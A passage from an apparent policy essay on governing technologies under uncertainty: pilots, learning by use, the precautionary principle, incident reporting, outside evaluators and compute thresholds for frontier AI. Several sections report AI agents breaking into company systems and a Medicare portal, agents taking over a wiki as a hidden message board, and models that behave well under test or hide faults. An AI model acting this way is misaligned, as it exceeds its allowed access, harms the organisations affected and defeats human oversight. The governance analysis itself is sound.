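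If only use can reveal the harm, waiting is worth nothing, because the government knows no more when the second period begins than it did before. Using the technology then would bring 10 in benefits and cause 15 in harm on average, so the government doesn't use it and gets 0. If people can stop using the technology, starting at once is worth 17, because they get 10 in the first period, learn whether it is safe, and continue only if it is.

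The pilot earns only 1 in the first period, but it lets people go ahead safely in the second, so it is worth 8. That makes it the best choice when full use would be irreversible but a small trial can be undone.

A pilot has this value only if it reveals whether there is harm. Suppose it would expose the harm only one time in ten. If it ran without trouble, the chance of harm would still be about 28%, too high to go ahead, so the pilot would be worth only the 1 it earned. The swine flu vaccine posed this difficulty because Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared in only about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people. A trial of 10,000 would have had at most a 10% chance of producing even one case.

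Keeping an option open is also useless if the government cannot use it. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI governance, argues for keeping options open because AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and nobody knows what its benefits and risks would be. A government that waits to learn more needs staff who can understand the new information and the legal power to act on it.

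### Learning with time and learning with use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back.

Society learns as time passes without a disaster. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25 to 1, and after *t* quiet years the odds fall to 0.25 × e^(−*t*/20). The chance that a disaster is coming is therefore about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

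A sector should switch to a new technology once the yearly gain from doing so exceeds the yearly expected loss. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that loss by multiplying the chance of a disaster that year by the chance that the sector can't switch back, and by everything it would lose from then on. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

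If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. The better technology takes longer to spread for two reasons. It does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so people lose relatively little by starting a few years late.

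These dates depend on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost between one and five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the new technology could not return to the old one. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years, but this assumption fits poorly for a medicine that already works.

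The model gives a firmer reason to expect companies to move too early. A company weighs its gains only against the damage it will suffer itself, so the most dangerous uses may come first. For example, AI that spreads disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and compares it with learning by doing. In Gans's version of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so no harm can be discovered if nobody uses it.

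Harm can also occur in the first period in Gans's model. Allowing for this in the worked example, using the technology loses 5 on average in that period (10 minus 15). But if people can stop, the second period is still worth 7, so going ahead is worth 2 overall. A government that expects AI to do more harm than good this year might therefore still be right to allow it because of what people would learn.

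Gans works out how the chance to learn should change first-period adoption of AI. Here, an optimist would adopt it even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can stop | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists should speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists should not change |

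When the use of AI can't be reversed, optimists should limit it so that less of the economy is stuck with AI if it proves harmful. Pessimists may have reason to allow a little use if they can learn only that way and good results could change their minds.

The two papers disagree mainly about how people learn what a technology does, and much less about how dangerous AI is. History supports each view in some cases. Only ordinary driving showed what anti-lock brakes did to accident rates. But decades of using CFCs didn't reveal the damage to the ozone layer, and the harm from asbestos appeared too late to help the workers who had breathed it in. Learning by doing works only if someone looks for the harm and it appears while people can still stop.

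For AI, the answer depends on the danger. Testers can check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and nobody has to make one. They can learn much less in a laboratory about how AI will affect schools. Gans suggests that AI might discourage students by making essays easy to fake but might also give them a personal tutor, and a short trial would show neither effect properly. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn about the technology, and they suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. That moves them closer to Gans, who finds that even a pessimist may want a limited trial.

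### The precautionary principle

These models require probabilities, and nobody may have usable ones for a new technology. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Its best-known version is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

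This is a weak form of the principle, because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing without saying what to do. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger form when they met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. According to their statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces, people should take precautions against any threat an activity poses to health or the environment, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

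*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes four versions of the precautionary principle that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. They would have required very different things of British officials in 1911, when the evidence against asbestos was suggestive but limited.

| Version | What it would have meant for asbestos in 1911 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Officials could limit dust without waiting for proof |
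| Margin of safety | Officials set the dust limit well below any level known to cause harm |
| Best available technology | Factories install the best dust extraction on sale, unless they can show there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | Factories stop using asbestos, unless they can show there is no appreciable risk |

Sunstein considers the weak forms of the precautionary principle sensible. People buy smoke alarms without knowing that there will be a fire, and no rational society demands certainty before it acts. But he rejects the strong form because almost any choice carries some risk to health or the environment, so the principle would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

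A strict rule against possible harm would have forbidden both using nitrites to preserve bacon and other cured meats and banning them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form chemicals in the body that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning.

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle seems to give an answer only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they assume that nature is kinder than technology. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. They also tend to ignore how unlikely a disaster is and what side effects a new rule might have.

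In 1978 the American government required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism. So when two risks seem to conflict, it can be worth looking for a third option before choosing between them, though this requires funding for research.

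In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong form partly because companies have to study the risks if they must show that their products are safe. But as Ethyl's own research on lead showed, this helps only if someone independent checks the findings. Gans's distinction also shows that no company can ever meet the burden of proof if only use can reveal whether a technology is safe.

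Some philosophers have turned the principle into an exact rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst result is −30 for irreversible use and 0 for waiting, so maximin favours waiting. If people can stop, the worst result of use is +10, so maximin favours going ahead. But it would give the same answers even if the chance of harm were one in a million, which is absurd.

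The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about faster medical progress, but someone with an incurable disease will care a great deal.

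### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle expect many false alarms, in which governments act against dangers that don't exist. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* asked industry representatives for examples and received none that its editors thought suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then collected 88 alleged cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts.

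They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For this evidence they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and then on published studies, and they found only four cases that qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
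|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics looked at too few of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label on it, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused cancer in rats did not apply to humans. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to return in force, but the blight did not return in force that year.

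Acting on an alarm can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the swine flu programme. The flu epidemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people and cost about $3.9 billion. Counting only money, the programme was worth funding if it had more than about a 1 in 29 chance of preventing a similar epidemic. But it later cost another $83 million in compensation, and 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome were reported, including six deaths.

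In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the review labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Cox says it sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact, or a statistical link as proof of a cause. Reviewers using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, so they would find few false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They describe their criteria openly, but the criteria favour a low count of false alarms, because scientists can seldom be highly confident that something is harmless. The 88 cases also include some where nobody acted or where the dispute was about something else, so four in 88 doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong. Without those cases, 28 real risks, 4 false alarms and 32 open questions remain. If every open question proved to be a real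 risk, 6% of the 64 would be false alarms. If none did, the share would be 56%, assuming that regulators had acted in all of them.

Some harms caused by alarm also fall outside the review's definition. No government restricted the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, so the review does not count it. But fear led fewer parents in Britain to have their children vaccinated. The review does show that many supposed false alarms were not false, which is a useful warning to anyone who quotes a list of them. But it cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

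### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely through trial and error. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee that nothing will go wrong also prevents the small mistakes that would have taught people how to avoid large ones.

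Wildavsky also argued that safety and danger often come from the same source. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. A technology that brings new risks may also make a society richer and better able to deal with other risks. Because most surprises cannot be foreseen, Wildavsky recommended relying mostly on resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it. He thought prevention made sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

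Delay can do great harm. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, or about 39,000 a day on average. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers had shown within months that the vaccines worked. But the trials were too small to reveal the heart inflammation that some of the vaccines occasionally cause in young men, which doctors discovered after millions of people had been vaccinated. Waiting for a trial large enough to find it would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

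People notice harm from delay less than harm from a bad product, because nobody can identify the patients whom a missing medicine would have saved. Food irradiation is a smaller example. It kills bacteria that make people ill, but American regulators approved no further uses from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that treating 10% of poultry would have saved the United States up to $50 million a year, but they reply that better hygiene could have achieved much the same.

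Delay sometimes works well. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a US drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States could wait for evidence because people in other countries were already using the drug and suffering the harm. A country cannot protect itself this way from a technology whose harm crosses borders.

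Trial and error also fails if people do not recognise their errors or are slow to admit them. Wildavsky's later book *But Is It True?* (1995), a source for many of the 88 alleged false alarms, played down the dangers of acid rain and global warming, both of which the review classed as real.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread as slowly. Factories took almost 40 years to gain much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. A slow spread gives people time to notice problems and fix them.

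They think precaution suits AI badly because its risks are hard to determine before anyone uses it. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it, which was no help to a doctor who had not yet noticed the sepsis.

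Narayanan and Kapoor expect most failures to be small at first because organisations give AI responsibility in steps. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Developers of self-driving cars followed this pattern. Their work took more than two decades because they expanded the tests only as far as safety allowed.

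Their prediction about the economy has held up fairly well so far, but the argument that failures will start small is weaker. The AI agents that broke into other companies in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, before any customer had trusted them with anything. A model that recognises a test might also behave well in every minor job and badly in a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that deception by AI is an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI, but developers have not solved it.

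*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) stresses that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. It still argues for resilience over restricting what companies can release. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, for example, and hospitals can repair their software, whichever model an attacker uses. If models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, restrictions delay attackers only briefly. The paper acknowledges that governments have invested far too little in resilience.

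Recent cyberattacks support part of this view. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, but thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The victims were evidently not following that practice, and resilience helps only if it is in place before an attack.

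### Errors that nobody survives

Society can learn by trial and error only if people survive their errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in a 2002 paper on threats to human existence, and developed a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for technologies that mainly help, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

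Nuclear weapons might have been such a technology. They require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists in the early 1930s could not have known that. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, and stopping 299 of them would still leave one able to set off a bomb.

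The worked example shows why a cautious pilot may not help. The pilot's value of 8 depends on people discovering the harm before it strikes. Suppose instead that the full damage of 50 strikes in the first period if anyone uses the technology at all. A pilot then gains 1, causes average damage of 15 and leaves 7 for the second period, for a total of −7, which is worse than doing nothing. If the damage were human extinction, there would also be no second period in which to use the lesson.

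In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could test this with a small trial, so his colleagues calculated that it would not happen, and they were right. But in 1954 American scientists badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Learning about some dangers in advance may be the only acceptable option, but it is not always reliable.

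Bostrom's argument is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether a technology is a black ball before inventing it. If people followed the strong precautionary principle and refused every technology that might conceivably be a black ball, they might give up a technology that could have saved them from a pandemic or an asteroid. Bostrom considers much stronger surveillance and global government as possible protection, but either could lead to a tyranny that lasts indefinitely, which would also be an error people could not correct. He presents the existence of a black ball as a hypothesis.

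Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and card players can calculate odds exactly, but we have no record or precise model of AI catastrophes. Forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using these guesses to restrict people's freedom imposes a belief that reasonable people can reject. But a government that decides against restrictions also relies on a guess, namely that the danger is small enough to accept.

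A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, and counting every death equally, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. That is a small reduction, but a delay won't achieve it unless people use the time to make AI safer and unless less careful developers also wait.

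When economists weigh growth against the risk of extinction, their answers depend on values as well as facts. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, summarised by Acemoglu and Lensman, AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of ending humanity. Whether people should use it depends mainly on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra wealth can improve their lives. If there is a limit, people who are already rich have less reason to take the risk.

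### What evidence would favour each?

The dispute turns partly on facts that people can investigate for each technology, and often for each use of it.

| Question | Evidence for waiting | Evidence for proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| How do people discover harm? | Tests catch most serious faults before anyone uses the product | Serious faults keep appearing in use after thorough testing |
| How soon does it appear? | Years later | Within days or weeks |
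| Can people stop? | Users depend on it, or anyone can copy it | Its maker can withdraw it, and users have alternatives |
| How bad could the first error be? | A single use could do damage on a huge scale | Damage stays in proportion to the amount of use |
| What does delay cost? | Something else does the job nearly as well | People are dying of something it could prevent |

A hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' records has good reason to start with a pilot. It can try the model in one ward, have pharmacists check the summaries and stop within a day if they find too many mistakes.

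A developer has good reason to wait before publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. Nobody can withdraw the model after release, one misuse could kill a great many people, and testers can measure much of the model's ability to help with such work beforehand. Meanwhile, the developer can offer most of the benefits by running the model on its own computers and refusing dangerous requests.

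Training a far more capable model is the hardest case. Developers cannot fully learn what it will do without building it, which favours proceeding, but if it escaped their control they might not get a second chance. The decision depends largely on whether small failures come before serious ones. If researchers found that weaker models reliably show the same faults as the stronger models that follow them, developers could proceed in steps and correct each fault while it was minor. But if some faults appear suddenly as models grow, or models hide them until they are able to succeed, a good record with weaker models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. It would then make sense to wait until researchers could detect those faults another way.

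## Which forms of governance could close the gap?

Governments and companies can narrow the gap between developing a technology and understanding it in two ways. They can detect harms sooner, or they can make it easier to change course so that harms discovered late do less damage. The steamboat inspectors' pressure test exposed weak boilers before they could burst on the river. A hospital that keeps its old record system during a trial of AI can change course by going back to that system.

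### Collingridge's own remedies

Most of Collingridge's advice was about keeping technologies easy to change. He thought people could seldom forecast a technology's effects but could judge from the start how hard a mistake would be to correct. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing technologies with low fixed costs, and finding and repairing errors faster.

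These remedies usually cost something. Suppose a city can build one large power station for $4 billion or twenty small ones for $250 million each, a total of $5 billion. If the city tries one small station before ordering the rest, a fault that makes the design useless would lose it $250 million instead of $4 billion. The small stations save $3.75 billion if there is such a fault and cost an extra $1 billion if there isn't, so they are the better choice when the chance of a fault is above about 21%.

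Users of frontier AI can follow this advice more easily than its developers can. A hospital can buy from two suppliers, start with one ward and keep staff who can do the work by hand. Developers train a few very large models in expensive data centres. They use similar methods, so one fault in those methods could affect every supplier's model. Some errors also take much longer to find than others. A pharmacist may notice a missing drug within a day, but a shortage of doctors who can check the summaries might take twenty years to appear.

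Collingridge's remedies can conflict. Publishing a model's weights gives users more options, because they can run it without depending on its developer, but nobody can recall the copies if the model proves dangerous.

Genus and Stirling write that Collingridge wanted people to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps. Applied strictly, this would rule out publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a virus. It would also rule out training any system whose first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, which is further than governments have gone. They also draw a milder lesson, that the state should not favour one technology with subsidies or tax breaks. A government could follow this by making data centres pay the full cost of their land and electricity.

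### Anticipation and responsible innovation

Anticipatory governance means building the capacity to manage a technology while intervention can still work. Officials look for early signs of change, write several scenarios for how the technology might develop, and ask what they would do in each. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, stress that the aim is to help institutions steer, not to predict the future with certainty.

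Responsible innovation is a related approach that European research funders took up in the 2010s. Researchers and companies are meant to anticipate possible effects, include people who would not normally have a say, reflect on their own purposes, and change course if necessary. For example, managers at a hospital considering buying AI to summarise records might ask what junior doctors would no longer learn, invite nurses and patients to discuss the plan, acknowledge that their main aim is to save money, and then change or drop the plan.

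Responding is possible only if someone has the power to change the plan. In 2011 British researchers wanted to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day cool the planet by putting particles in the stratosphere. A panel reviewed the plan with questions much like these, and its public funder postponed the test so the researchers could consult more people. The researchers cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute.

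Genus and Stirling object that responsible innovation does little to address differences in power. Companies and officials often make the main commitments before they consult anyone, so the public discusses how to introduce a technology and seldom whether to choose a different one. Collingridge wanted the affected groups to share power, each with a veto. But he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, and any one group could veto a safety rule that most people want.

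Managers at AI developers hold most of the power to respond. A citizens' panel cannot postpone a training run unless a law or the company gives it that right. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024 and found that they considered more citizen participation desirable but unlikely. The sample was small and included very few people from industry, but the experts favored participation, so they had no obvious reason to underestimate its chances.

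### Incident reporting

People can learn a lot about a new technology from an accident, but only if they hear about it. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

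*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before disclosing it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) defines observational lag as the time before officials can see a technology's effects, and distinguishes it from the time they then take to act. Australian officials could not begin to act on the Medicare breach for about three months.

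Laws on data breaches usually make the organisation that held the data report a break-in, but it can't report one it hasn't noticed. A rule for AI agents therefore has to put the duty on the developer, whose records show what the agent did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for the largest models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one in Australia, would probably not qualify.

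Incident reports are most useful when one agency collects them from every company. Suppose five developers' AI agents share a fault that causes an incident at each company once every ten months on average. If it takes three incidents to recognise the pattern, a developer that sees only its own incidents will need about 30 months, while an agency that receives reports from all five will need about six.

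Companies may keep quiet about AI incidents if every report leads to punishment. American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A law on AI incidents could offer similar leniency for prompt reports and impose heavy fines for hiding an incident.

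Someone also has to find out why the incident happened. In July 2026, METR set out which questions outside investigators should answer after an agent misbehaves, what access they might need, and how they should share their findings.

### Access for outside assessors

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Outside assessors can look for problems earlier if the developer gives them access. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI.

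One reason to inform the public, and not just an auditor, is that nobody has settled how to do the audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies make no standard claims about risk for an auditor to check, and that nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. American steamboat inspectors had a similar problem under the 1838 act, which set no criteria for a safe boiler. If companies published more of their evidence, other researchers could find mistakes in it and develop better methods.

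The usual objection is that some of this evidence would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the company started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, and that METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

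OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. Assessors need that procedure because they cannot repair a dangerous fault or stop a training run themselves. These arrangements currently depend on the goodwill of AI companies, which could decline to renew them after a damaging report.

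### Training-compute thresholds

Legislators want the strictest duties to apply only to the models that could do the most harm. To pick them out, they have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations.

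The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers must publish a report on each new model above that level, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

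One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can measure its abilities until it exists. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

But compute is a poor guide to a model's ability if developers learn to train capable models with less of it. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed far higher figures. California's duty to report on each new model above 10^26 operations would therefore not apply to most of that year's Claude models. A commenter on the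 forum LessWrong replied that the largest models, such as Mythos, may well have exceeded the threshold (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If so, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that reliance on the training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the change to affect it more than most.

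Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and a threshold ten times lower would make up for about 15 months of progress. It would also cover some older models that nobody considers dangerous any more.

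OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training turns it into an assistant. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Faisal lists the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

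| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on pre-training loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable because of its later training. Developers could also game such a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider agreement.

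Kaplan would replace it with a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but developers can apply the first two only after training the model.

Rules can therefore base some duties on the compute used to train a model and others on what the model can do. METR's *AI action plan comment*, written for the US government in 2025, suggests preparing to use compute to decide which developers must report training runs and show their safety plans to outsiders, and to use a model's abilities to decide which developers need stronger security. Compute is a reasonably good early sign of where officials should look, but a compute threshold could miss a company that makes many small, efficient models. To cover such companies, a law could also apply to any developer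 that spends more than a set amount on AI research, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

### Approval before release

Under a stricter system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had approved it. Many countries already regulate medicines this way. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a drug that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under such a rule, people learn about a product's risks earlier because the company has to do the research before release.

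Regulators can also make their decisions easier to change by letting approvals expire. In the EU, for example, the first approval of a new pesticide ingredient lasts at most ten years, after which its maker has to apply again with current evidence. A licence for a frontier model would have to be much shorter, since a model can go from the best in the world to outdated within a year.

China already makes companies pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Much of the review concerns political content, so China's experience is weak evidence of how well requiring approval before release would work for catastrophic risks.

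Approval before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A regulator could instead require approval before training or before internal use. It would then have no finished model to test, so it would have to judge a safety case based largely on plans and experience with earlier models.

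The companies might also come to control the regulator. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the companies it covers, because each company has far more at stake in the rules than any member of the public. Large AI developers could afford a long approval process more easily than new competitors, and they employ most of the experts a regulator would need to hire.

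### Pauses on recombinant DNA and mirror life

A moratorium stops some kinds of work for everyone while people learn more. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause.

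In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments with recombinant DNA could resume, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. For some riskier experiments, scientists would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear.

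Asilomar did well on both tests. Researchers learned about the dangers from experiments that began under strict conditions, and the weakened bacteria limited the damage a mistake could do. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet. AI developers have large revenues and strong competitors, and no equivalent of a weakened bacterium for a model that can find its way out of a test environment.

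Critics complained that scientists at Asilomar had judged the safety of their own work and had set aside ethics and biological weapons. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to review them. After several months the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The residents had more influence than people in most public consultations, because the experiments could not go ahead until the council had decided. Some scientists complained instead that there had been too much caution. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and thought the dangers imaginary.

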